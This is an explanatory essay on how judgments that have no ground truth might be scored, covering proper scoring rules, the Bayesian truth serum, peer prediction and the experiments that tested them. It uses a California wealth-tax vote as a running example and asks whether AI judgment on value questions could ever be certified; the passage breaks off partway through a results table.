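# Scoring value judgments without ground truth: peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and later approval

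## What does it mean to score a judgment that nobody can check?

Examiners and forecasting tournaments score an answer by comparing it with an independent record of the right one, which researchers call the ground truth. Many political questions have no such record, such as which policies are just or whether shorter hospital queues matter more than smaller school classes. Researchers have proposed two kinds of methods for scoring answers to these questions. One compares a person's answer with other people's answers, and the other compares it with what citizens approve of later, after they have reflected or lived with the results.

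A forecaster says that US unemployment will exceed 6% at some point before the end of 2028, and a citizen says that a one-time tax on the wealth of billionaires is just. The forecast is a factual judgment, a claim about what is or will be the case. The citizen has made an evaluative judgment, a claim about what is good, just, better or worth doing. The forecast is bold, since unemployment stood at 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). By early 2029, anyone will be able to check it against the official monthly figures, which appear in publications like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). There is no date by which the citizen's judgment can be checked.

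### How a scoring rule handles the forecast

A forecast of "70%" is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so a scoring rule assigns it a number based on the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probabilities she believes. The rule is strictly proper if any other statement lowers her expected score.

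The logarithmic score is the one such rule worth remembering, according to *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose she believes that the chance of unemployment passing 6% is 70%. Her expected score, by her own lights, is then:

- if she says 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61
- if she says 90%: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76

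Exaggerating raises her score a little if unemployment does pass 6% (−0.11 instead of −0.36) and lowers it a lot if it does not (−2.30 instead of −1.20). For any belief p and report q, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p.

Some rules that seem reasonable lack this property. If the organisers paid her the probability she had put on the actual outcome, saying 70% would earn her 0.58 on average and saying 100% would earn her 0.70, so she would do best to claim to be certain. Forecasting sites therefore use proper rules. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which measures squared error, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

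All of these calculations need an outcome. Gneiting and Raftery write the forecaster's reward as S(P, x), where P is the forecast and x is the event that occurs. The judgment that the tax is just has no x. The citizen could still say that she is 70% sure, but no office will ever publish the answer, so her logarithmic score can't be calculated.

### Facts and values on one ballot

Most political questions contain both kinds of judgment, and the two can often be separated. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires, with most of the money reserved for health care. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40*, supporters wrote that the tax would raise about $100 billion, and opponents wrote that it would cost the state $25 billion in revenue. Economists at the Hoover Institution,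 a research centre at Stanford, expected it to collect about $40 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's fiscal adviser, predicted in *Proposition 40* (2026) that it would raise tens of billions of dollars over several years, with a possible loss of up to $1 billion a year in income tax, and warned that nobody could be sure how billionaires would respond.

These are rival forecasts, and tax receipts would have provided much of the evidence needed to rank them. Voters rejected the measure (ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026), so there will be no receipts. But everyone still knows what kind of record would have tested the forecasts.

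Supporters also wrote that billionaires should pay "their fair share", and it is hard to say what record could check that claim. Two people could agree on exactly how much the tax would raise and who would leave the state, and still disagree about whether California may take 5% of a lawfully acquired fortune.

A vote combines a value judgment with a forecast. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician quoted in the ABC News story, said that he would like billionaires to have less money but planned to vote no because he did not believe the tax would work. A score for his ballot would therefore reflect some unknown mixture of his values and his forecast. The vote count also doesn't settle the value question. The losing campaign, which its opponents had outspent, replied that "buying an election is not the same as winning the debate". That complaint is coherent, whether or not it is fair, because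 most people talk as though a majority can be wrong about justice.

### Why the question arises for AI

On factual questions, people can already test whether machines judge better than humans, even if they could not have made the forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant margin. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems on that separate benchmark are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human predictions date from 2024.

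Suppose someone proposes giving an AI system authority over tax policy, arguing that it judges such matters better than voters and ministers do. Much of the job involves value judgments, which forecasting scores do not measure. The people subject to its decisions would need certification, which here means evidence that one judge is better than another, in a form that people can assess even if they cannot judge the answers themselves.

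Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, doubts that value judgments can ever have a ground truth. He argues that chess players are right to trust chess engines because chess has fixed rules and a definite result. Asking ordinary users whether an AI's moral judgments are good begs the question, since the users are fallible, and asking supposedly wise people begs it in another way. People may also not notice that this ground truth is missing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the phrase "values laundering" for cases in which an AI system appears to resolve a trade-off neutrally and the choice of values goes unnoticed.

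Better judgment would not by itself give an AI the right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that even demonstrably better policy results would leave open whether an agent has that right. But the proposal to hand over authority assumes that the AI judges better, and if laypeople cannot verify that assumption, the argument has a problem before the question of legitimacy arises.

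### Four claims that a score might support

A high score on a value question could mean any of four things, ranging from a modest claim to an ambitious one, and it is easy to mistake support for a modest claim for support for a more ambitious one.

The lowest standard is that the answer is *sincere*. If the citizen calls the wealth tax just, they believe it is and are not saying so to please a pollster or an employer.

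The next claim is that the answer is *informative*, which sincerity does not guarantee. Someone who has never thought about the tax may repeat a party's line in good faith, giving an answer that anyone who knew the party could have predicted. An informative answer conveys what the literature calls a signal, an opinion or piece of evidence that the respondent held privately before reporting. Other people learn something from it, if only how the tax looks to someone who has considered it.

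A higher claim is that the answer is *correct*, meaning that the tax is in fact just. The highest claim is that the author, whether a person or a machine, is *superior*, meaning a better judge of such questions than other people are. This claim has to hold for questions that nobody has asked yet, so a single correct answer, which may be luck, does not establish it.

The rungs do not strictly imply one another. A lobbyist who privately thinks the tax unjust might praise it for a fee and happen to be right. The ladder matters because evidence for a lower claim does not amount to evidence for a higher one. A perfect lie detector could show that millions of Californians on both sides of Proposition 40 were sincere without helping to settle their dispute.

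Scoring can give forecasters a reason to be sincere and show whether their forecasts are informative, correct and better than other people's. A strictly proper rule provides the reason to be sincere. To measure how informative forecasts are, Gneiting and Raftery describe skill scores that compare them with a reference such as the historical average, with 0 for a forecast no better than the reference and 1 for an ideal one. Correctness is judged over many forecasts, so about 70% of the events a forecaster put at 70% should happen. Forecasters can also be ranked by their average scores, but Gneiting and Raftery add that this is straightforward only if everyone has answered the same questions, because some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others. The tests of informativeness, correctness and superiority all use the outcomes directly, and even the incentive to be sincere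 works only because the forecaster expects an outcome to arrive.

### Williams's circle

In *Does this democracy work?*, the philosopher Richard Williams (2025) calls the general form of this difficulty the "fundamental problem of evaluation". He is writing about epistemic democrats, who defend democracy by arguing that voting or deliberation tends to find the right decision. To know that a decision was just, they need to know that the procedure behind it was reliable, but to check that, they need to know which of its decisions were just.

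Williams takes the idea from the philosophy of science, where the standard example is a thermometer. A chemist who wants to know the temperature of some water needs an accurate thermometer, but to find out whether her thermometer is accurate, she needs to know the temperature of the water. If she has no independent way to check either, she is stuck. The same problem arises with an election, a panel of experts or an AI system in place of the thermometer, and Williams says it is just as serious for those who favour rule by experts.

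One might try to break the circle by starting with the procedure. The crude version is to define the thermometer as accurate, or the voters' choice as correct. Then neither could ever be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that scientists keep finding better thermometers. Epistemic democrats prefer to examine what goes into the procedure. They often appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a large majority almost certainly chooses correctly if voters are sincere, think independently and are each more likely than not to choose correctly. But nobody can tell whether real voters meet that last condition on questions of justice without a list of right answers to check them against.

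Proxies do not help much. Williams discusses a study by William Berger and Adam Sales, who found that American voters usually pick the presidential candidate who is better for economic growth. He accepts the finding for the sake of argument but replies that this candidate need not be the better one for justice. He also grants that many voters' belief in campaign lies is some reason to doubt the result of the Brexit referendum. But voters may have chosen correctly despite the lies, or even because of them, if the lies cancelled out other mistakes.

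The alternative is to start with outcomes. Chemists can test a thermometer in boiling water because they take the water's temperature to be fixed. David Estlund, one of the main theorists of epistemic democracy, proposes a similar test for political procedures, using a short list of "primary bads" such as war, famine and genocide that everyone has reason to avoid. If a procedure avoids them, we have some reason to trust it on other matters. Williams objects that people disagree about what belongs on the list (every war, or only the worst?). He also points out that a thermometer can be right at boiling point and wrong at every other temperature. Similarly, voters may take great care to avoid famine but very little care over the tax code.

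He makes a similar point about facts and values. Experts who agree on the facts still differ in their values, so a good record on factual questions is weak evidence of good judgment about values. An AI system's good forecasting record is therefore not enough reason to trust its opinion on wealth taxes.

The circularity is less of a problem where people agree. Nearly everyone agrees that genocide is wrong, and getting this wrong would disqualify an AI system as a judge. Such cases can identify a terrible judge, but they are much less useful for identifying the best one, because we want a better judge to help with cases on which people disagree. Williams leans towards using judgments about procedures and judgments about outcomes to correct each other over time, as chemists did with temperature.

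### Two substitutes for the missing record

Both families of scoring methods respond to this problem by replacing the missing record with one that somebody can collect.

To score against peers, a researcher puts the same question to many respondents and scores each answer by its statistical relation to the others. The Bayesian truth serum, for instance, gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The scores can be computed as soon as everyone has replied.

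To score a judgment against later approval, or delayed endorsement, a researcher goes back to citizens after they have reflected, deliberated or experienced the results, and asks whether they now approve. Their answers provide something like an outcome to score against. "Most Californians will think in 2036 that voters were right to reject the tax" is a forecast, and the logarithmic score can handle it like any other, but it scores the prediction of approval rather than the judgment itself.

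Prewitt would say that both methods change the question from whether *Oppenheimer* is a great film to whether most moviegoers reported thinking so. He also worries that if people come to defer to an AI system's value judgments, their answers will drift towards its answers, and its measured agreement with them will rise even if the system has not improved.

How much the substitution loses depends on what "correct" means, which philosophers dispute. Realists about value hold that the tax is just or unjust whatever anyone thinks of it. Other people's answers and later approval can then be evidence of whether it is just, but they can all be wrong together. Many anti-realists hold that correctness depends on human attitudes, for example on what the members of a society would endorse after proper reflection. On that view, later approval under the right conditions might come close to being what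 makes a judgment correct. More austere anti-realists may think that calling a tax just only expresses an attitude towards it, in which case the top two rungs of the ladder must be reinterpreted or dropped.

Williams's circle requires only a standard of correctness separate from the procedure under test, so it does not presuppose realism. He quotes Estlund and Hélène Landemore, who allow that the standard might be an "intersubjective, culturally-dependent and temporary construct". If a society can fall short of its own standard, it still needs some way to find out when it has.

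## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward an honest minority opinion?

Scoring answers by how well they agree with the majority rewards people for hiding opinions they suspect are unpopular. Drazen Prelec, a professor of management and economics at MIT, proposed a way round this problem in the journal *Science* in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum (BTS) compares an answer's popularity with respondents' predictions of that popularity, so an opinion can score well even if few people hold it. For example, if 15% of respondents call inheritance unjust and they had collectively predicted 8%, that opinion scores well.

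### Two questions and two scores

A BTS survey asks each respondent to choose one of several answers and to predict what percentage of respondents will choose each of them. The chosen answer earns an information score:

information score = log (actual share of the answer ÷ geometric mean of the shares predicted for it)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. With natural logarithms, an answer given by 30% of people scores about +0.41 if the geometric mean of the predictions for it was 20%, and about −0.41 if that mean was 45%. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, call answers that are more common than predicted "surprisingly common".

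The prediction earns a score of its own:

prediction score = the sum, over all the possible answers, of actual share × log (predicted share ÷ actual share)

A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. This is in effect the logarithmic score used for forecasts, with the survey's own results as the outcome, so respondents do best by stating the share they really expect each answer to get.

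A respondent's total is the sum of the two scores. The researcher can give the prediction score more or less weight, but if the weights are equal, the totals of all respondents add up to zero. This happens because the mean prediction is a geometric mean, so its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the predictions. Averaged over all respondents, the information score is the sum of share × log (share ÷ mean prediction). The average prediction score is the sum of share × log (mean prediction ÷ share), which is the same quantity with a minus sign. The group therefore loses as much for failing to predict surprising answers as it gains from giving them, and one respondent can gain only at the expense of others.

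### A supporter of the wealth tax in a hostile suburb

Suppose a researcher asks the residents of a large suburb whether a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth is just. Everyone starts out believing that either 40% or 10% of residents think it is, with equal probability. Ana thinks the tax is just. She knows she is in the minority either way, so a survey that paid for agreeing with the majority would pay her to say no.

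Under BTS, her reasoning goes as follows.

1. A resident picked at random is four times as likely to support the tax if the share is 40% as if it is 10%. Ana treats herself as such a resident, so her own opinion raises the probability of the 40% case from 50% to 80%. By Bayes' rule, this is (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1).
2. She therefore expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of residents to agree with her.
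3. Opponents of the tax reason in the same way from their own opinion. They give the 40% case a probability of only 40%, and expect 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% of residents to say yes.
4. The mean prediction depends on how many residents of each kind there are. If 40% support the tax, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.34^0.4 × 0.22^0.6, or about 26%. If 10% support it, the mean is about 23%.

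If everyone else is honest, the information scores are these:

| Actual share of "yes" | Mean prediction for "yes" | Score for "yes" | Mean prediction for "no" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26.2% | +0.42 | 73.0% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23.0% | −0.83 | 76.7% | +0.16 |

Ana gives the top row a probability of 80% and the bottom row 20%. On average she expects:

- if she says yes: 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 ≈ 0.17
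- if she says no: −0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.16 ≈ −0.12

She does better by giving her unpopular opinion. Her neighbour Ben, who thinks the tax is unjust, gives the top row 40% and the bottom row 60%. He expects a score of about 0.02 for saying no and −0.33 for saying yes, so he should be honest too.

### Why your own opinion looks underestimated

The same reasoning works without numbers. Ana lives in the suburb, so her own support for the tax is evidence about opinion there. Ben lacks that evidence, so she expects more support than he does. She also knows that Ben and people like him have made lower predictions than hers, which will pull the average down. Since her own estimate is the best she can make, she must think that the average is too low and that support for the tax will be surprisingly common.

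Ben can say the same about opposition to the tax. They cannot both be right about which answer will do better, but each has good reason to bet on their own. Weaver and Prelec compare this to two candidates who reach different answers in an exam. At least one is wrong, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe.

People seem to generalise from themselves. Weaver and Prelec describe a 1977 experiment in which psychologists asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing. Dozens of later studies found the same pattern, which psychologists named the false consensus effect because they took it for an egocentric mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational. If someone knows nothing about a group except that they belong to it, their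 own answer is still evidence about the group, as a sample of one.

### What the proof assumes

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under BTS, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting as long as everyone else is honest. The proof relies on several assumptions, and Ana's case shows what goes wrong without them.

One requirement is a common prior. All residents have to start from the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, so that people who share an opinion also make the same prediction. Suppose Ana thinks the local newspaper has convinced everyone else that half the suburb supports the tax, while she still expects 34%. She therefore thinks "yes" will probably be less common than predicted. She expects a score of about −0.50 for saying yes and +0.26 for saying no, so she expects to do better by lying. The same is true of anyone who thinks their own opinion is less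 popular than other people believe.

Respondents also have to reason by Bayes' rule, or at least treat their own opinion as evidence. If nobody in the suburb did so, supporters and opponents would both predict 25%. Each would then expect a score of about −0.22 for saying yes and −0.02 for no, so even the supporters would do better to say no.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents fit this description exactly. They write that the idea of a prior belief, formed before considering one's own preference, "probably has little psychological reality", and that the predictions of like-minded people vary a good deal. They also note that honesty is not the only equilibrium. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, adds the assumption that respondents care only about their score, which leaves out shame and the wish to please the interviewer.

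Even when the assumptions hold, the incentive can be very weak. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies BTS to language models, restates two conditions under which Prelec found that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. The first is that the public already knows how opinion divides. If everyone in the suburb knew from reliable polls that 25% support the tax, they would all predict 25%, and both answers would score zero. This is a serious limitation for politics, where pollsters have measured opinion on the most prominent questions. The second condition is that people give the same answer for different reasons. A libertarian may call the tax unjust because it takes property, and a socialist because it takes too little. Ben can then infer less from his own "no" about why his neighbours might say no, and so about how many of them will.

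### Small groups

The proof also assumes a very large sample, in which no single respondent can shift the actual shares or the mean predictions. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that the original method can reward lying when there are only three people. Their example assumes a 70% chance that 80% of people hold an opinion and a 30% chance that 10% do. Someone who holds the opinion expects another person to share it with 76% probability. On average, she would score 0.19 by being honest and −0.24 by lying in a very large group, but −0.45 by being honest and +0.30 by lying in a group of three.

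The reversal happens because the small-sample version of the formula compares her answer with the answer and prediction of one other person at a time. It adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" so that no share is ever zero. If the other person agrees with her, the share of "yes" is two thirds. But someone with her opinion predicts 76%, so the share falls below the prediction even when they agree. The number of respondents needed to prevent the reversal depends on the common prior, which the researcher doesn't know.

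Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works for any group of three or more. To score Ana, it uses Ben's prediction and the answer of a third resident, Carla. The researcher raises Ben's predicted probability of a "yes" if Ana said yes and lowers it if she said no. The size of the shift is Ben's figure or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller. The researcher then scores the shifted figure as a forecast of Carla's answer, using a quadratic rule that gives a forecast of y a score of 2y − y² if Carla says yes and 1 − y² if she says no. The researcher separately scores Ana's own prediction against Carla's answer by the same rule.

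In the suburb, Ben predicts 22%, which a "yes" from Ana shifts to 44% and a "no" shifts to zero. If Ana knew Ben's prediction, she could infer that he opposes the tax. Combining his opinion with hers, she would put the chance of a "yes" from Carla at about 32%, which is closer to 44% than to zero. Ana's estimate is always higher than Ben's because her own support for the tax is evidence he did not have, so the figure shifted upwards is always the closer one. Allowing for the possibility that Ben might also support the tax, she expects a score of about 0.74 for an honest "yes" and 0.66 for a "no".

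This version never leaves a respondent owing money, whereas the original can give an infinitely bad score to someone who predicts 0% or 100%. However, it handles only questions with two answers, and it still requires respondents to share a common prior, though the researcher does not have to know it. Prelec lists later variants that allow more answers or drop the prediction question.

### Tests on conduct, recognition and coin flips

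These theorems concern ideal reasoners, so researchers have had to test separately whether ordinary people answer more honestly under BTS. In a survey published in 2012, Prelec and two colleagues e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists at US universities, of whom 2,155 replied. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, from leaving measures out of a paper to falsifying data. Because it was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents according to their scores, so they donated to charities the respondents chose. In one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's BTS score. The researchers told the control group only that they would make a donation.

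In the control group, 27% admitted to reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 35% in the BTS group. For stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared, the figures were 16% and 23%. For falsifying data, they were 0.6% and 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The two groups did not differ significantly on the other seven practices. The differences tended to be larger for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentive mattered most to people with something to hide. But because nobody knows how common these practices really are, the researchers had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty.

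It is also unclear whether the formula itself produced the confessions, because the psychologists did not see it. They read that it rewarded truthful answers and that they did not need to understand how it worked, and they received a link to the article in *Science*. This approach, which Prelec calls the "intimidation" method, might work just as well with a formula that did nothing.

Weaver and Prelec designed five experiments that deal with both problems. In four of them, people said which items on a list they recognised, and a third of the items were made up. The researchers could measure untruthfulness directly from claims to recognise made-up items, but the formula did not use knowledge of which items were real.

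In the first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognised each of 72 names and terms, 24 of which were invented. The BTS group heard that the top third of scorers would receive $25 each, while the control group had a one-in-three chance of $25 by lottery. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the control group, those payments raised claims to know the invented items from 20% to 42%. In the BTS group, the figure was 14% with or without them. Recognition of real items was almost the same under BTS as in the control group without the ten-cent payments, so BTS had not simply made people more reluctant to say yes. Claiming to know an invented item also lowered a person's score for at least 21 of the 24 invented items.

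A second experiment, with 117 students, showed respondents after each item what each answer had earned. Among those who also received 25 cents for every item they claimed to know, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over 60 items. In the third experiment, 27 people saw payments based on BTS scores but were told nothing about honesty or how the payments worked. They made about as many false claims as the control group at first, but significantly fewer by the last quarter of the survey. This is the best evidence that the scores can change behaviour without any promise that honesty pays, though it comes from a very small group.

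The fourth experiment compared BTS with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned a little extra for each item they recognised. The 70 participants claimed to know 52% of the invented items under oath and 21% under BTS.

The fifth experiment came closest to politics. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. BTS payments brought the hypothetical figure down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first. The researchers could check these answers against the binding vote. However, the comparison rests on only 114 people in four groups, and Weaver and Prelec cite an earlier study in which BTS reduced this kind of exaggeration without eliminating it.

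Coin flips provide another check. If many people flip a coin in private and report the result, nobody can tell which individuals are lying, but about half the reports should be heads, so a large excess of one result shows that some people lied. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues used coin flips and dice rolls to test BTS with several thousand online participants (*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, 2017). They found that BTS moved the reports closer to the honest distribution, and that paying the control group more did not have the same effect. BTS also changed the answers in a marketing survey, but without a known honest distribution for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether those answers were more honest.

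### Tests on moral and political attitudes

The evidence is much weaker for opinions. Philipp Schoenegger tried BTS on seven items from experimental philosophy, a field that surveys people about philosophical questions. His 402 participants rated their agreement with statements on subjects such as determinism, the nature of truth and the permissibility of torture. Half of them were told that an algorithm would judge their honesty and that the top third would receive a £1 bonus. The pattern of answers differed between the groups on four of the seven items in his main statistical test, on two in a second test and on none in a third. Answers on torture, modesty and moral responsibility, the items nearest to value judgments, were among those that did not change. Some of the other answers moved towards the middle of the scale and some towards the ends, and there was no independent record to show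 which group had been more honest.

The BTS group also differed from the control group in two other ways, since its members could expect a bonus and had to predict other people's answers. Either might have changed their responses. Stopping to consider what others think could make people reconsider their own view, for example. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, set out to separate these explanations in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the researchers collect the data. They assigned 706 people in the UK to one of four conditions:

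- ordinary payment
- ordinary payment with a chance of the same £1 bonus for "quality" answers
- ordinary payment with a prediction task beside each question
- the full BTS

Schoenegger and Verheyen found no significant difference between BTS and ordinary payment on any of the seven items, so there was no clear effect to explain. The extra money made no significant difference either. The prediction task changed the answers to one item, on the nature of truth, and they treat this as weak evidence that predicting affects people's own opinions.

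This failed replication does not prove that BTS has no effect on such questions. The average difference between the groups was about three quarters of what Schoenegger had first found, and one item missed the significance threshold by less than 0.00001. In a review published with the editor's decision (Ostojic, 2022, *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design*), Zoltan Dienes pointed out that the study was too small to detect every effect worth knowing about and asked for a more cautious conclusion. Schoenegger and Verheyen therefore reserved judgment on whether social scientists should adopt the method.

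Neville and Williams (2025) reported a more troubling result in *Does Truth Pay?*, another registered report. They asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people". They predicted that people would admit to more of these views under BTS. To make the promise of payment more credible, they paid one of the two BTS groups its first bonuses halfway through.

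BTS participants agreed with the statements less than the control group did. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 in the control group, 23.1 under BTS and 22.9 under BTS with the early payment. The difference between the control group and the two BTS groups was modest (0.36 standard deviations) but statistically significant. The early payment made no significant difference.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations. Participants who had just read that an algorithm would examine their answers may have become more anxious to look good, in which case the method backfired. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. In a fairly young sample, it may be respectable to agree that younger workers are more productive, and people who thought harder may have moved away from that view. We cannot tell which explanation is right, because there is no record of what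 the participants really thought.

In these experiments, BTS has worked best when people report something definite about themselves, such as whether they know a name or how a coin landed, and worst when they report attitudes. This may be because people often have no settled opinion on questions such as whether it is unjust to try to make groups equal, so an incentive for honesty has little effect. But the two disappointing studies were also the two registered reports, and they were larger than most of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, so some of the earlier successes may have been partly luck. There is little evidence so far that BTS makes people more sincere about contested political values.

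### Who earns the high scores

Suppose it did work on such questions, and everyone in Ana's suburb answered honestly. Prelec shows that each respondent's total score would then equal the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinion, plus the same constant for everyone. If 40% of residents support the tax, supporters score 0.42 and opponents −0.28, because supporters gave that outcome twice the probability that opponents did. If only 10% support it, supporters score −0.99 and opponents 0.11.

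The arguments for and against the tax are the same in both cases, as are Ana's reasons for supporting it, but the number of neighbours who agree with her differs. A high score means that someone's opinion led them to a better guess about other people's opinions. Someone with a low score may still have answered honestly. Prelec and others have argued that, for some factual questions, surprisingly popular answers also tend to be true, but their argument requires further assumptions about who knows what.

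BTS gives Ana a reason to say that the tax is just and Ben a reason to say that it is unjust, and at least one of them is mistaken if the question has a correct answer. So BTS is designed to encourage sincerity, the lowest rung of the ladder, and people can be sincere and wrong even about simple things. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of the people whose pay depended only on their BTS scores claimed to recognise "interjunction", a grammatical term that Weaver and Prelec had made up. They had probably confused it with "interjection", and most of them seem to have answered sincerely.

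## How does peer prediction score one person's answer with another's?

Peer prediction asks each respondent only for an opinion, whereas the Bayesian truth serum also asks for a prediction of everyone else's. The researcher converts the opinion into a forecast of another respondent's answer, then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against that person's actual answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for product reviews, grant panels and other settings where nobody can check people's ratings. Researchers now also use the name for the family of methods that followed.

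### From an answer to a forecast

Suppose the researcher returns to Ana's suburb, this time to ask whether shorter hospital queues matter more than smaller school classes. Everyone, including the researcher, starts out believing that either 70% or 30% of residents would say yes, and that the two are equally likely. Ana would say yes.

1. Ana's own opinion raises the probability of the 70% case from 50% to 70%, by Bayes' rule.
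2. The chance that another resident, Ben, would also say yes is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. For someone who would say no, the same reasoning gives 42%.
3. If Ana says yes, the researcher enters a forecast on her behalf that Ben will say yes with probability 58%. If she says no, the researcher enters 42%.
4. Once Ben has answered, Ana receives the logarithmic score of that forecast.

If Ben is honest, Ana expects:

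- if she says yes: 0.58 × ln 0.58 + 0.42 × ln 0.42 ≈ −0.68
- if she says no: 0.58 × ln 0.42 + 0.42 × ln 0.58 ≈ −0.73

She does better by being honest because the rule is strictly proper and she believes the 58% forecast. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself. The difference is only 0.05, but the researcher can multiply all the scores by the same positive number to make honesty worth the effort of thinking, and add a constant so that nobody loses money.

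Ana could also have done well here by guessing the more likely answer. Miller and colleagues give an example in which paying for simple agreement would encourage lying. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one pleases 85% of buyers while a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer suspects that the product is bad, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased. If the shop paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would claim to be pleased. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of about −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for false praise, because false praise would be scored as a 71% forecast that the next buyer will be pleased, which she thinks is too high.

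### What the researcher has to know

The method works with as few as two people, as Witkowski and Parkes point out, but only if they share a prior that the researcher knows. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, since a shopping site with thousands of reviews can see how many products please 10%, 50% or 90% of their buyers. A researcher who asks only once whether a wealth tax is just has no past ratings to use.

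Respondents may also know things that the researcher does not. Suppose Carla thinks that school classes matter more, but she has seen a poll she trusts showing that 65% of residents favour hospitals. If she honestly says no, the researcher will enter a 42% forecast that her peer says "yes", which she knows is too low. She expects a score of about −0.75 for saying no and −0.66 for saying yes, so she does better by lying. Miller and colleagues would let her report the poll as well as her opinion, which solves the problem but makes the survey longer and harder.

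They concede that one version of the problem has no such solution. An employee may have her own opinion of a project and some idea of her boss's. If her score depends on the boss's answer, she will shift her report towards the boss's opinion, and no scoring rule can recover her own opinion from it. Their best advice is to ask about several aspects separately, as restaurant guides do with food, decor and service, so that a respondent's other knowledge does not help her predict the next answer.

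### When everyone gives the same answer

As under the Bayesian truth serum, honesty is an equilibrium. But suppose all residents agree to say yes to the hospital question whatever they think. The researcher still enters a 58% forecast of yes for each of them, and the answer it is checked against is now always yes. Everyone scores ln 0.58, or about −0.54, which is higher than the −0.68 for honesty. A resident who breaks the agreement and says no scores ln 0.42, or about −0.87, so nobody has a reason to break it. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the researcher learns nothing about the residents' priorities.

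*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls such equilibria the "Achilles heel" of peer prediction and cites proofs that every method of this kind has at least one. When two people answer a single yes–no question and aren't asked for predictions, one of these equilibria always pays more than honesty.

To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues proposed choosing each person's peer at random after the answers were in. They also showed how to take each person's score out of someone else's, so that the group as a whole could not gain. They expected people to settle on honesty because it seemed the natural choice for strangers who could not easily communicate and might have scruples about lying.

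### The candy game

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested that expectation with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In each round of their game, three or four players visited a house at Halloween. The house gave out either 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears or 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears, with equal probability. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind. The clown then paid each player according to the claims of one or more of the others.

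The same players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. The researchers knew who had received which candy, so they could tell who was lying. They tested four payment rules in just over 100 games each.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an agreed pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
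|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46%, all claiming M&M's | about 5% |
| Matching on either candy pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all claiming gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimity gives players a reason to deviate | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, with three players against one | none |
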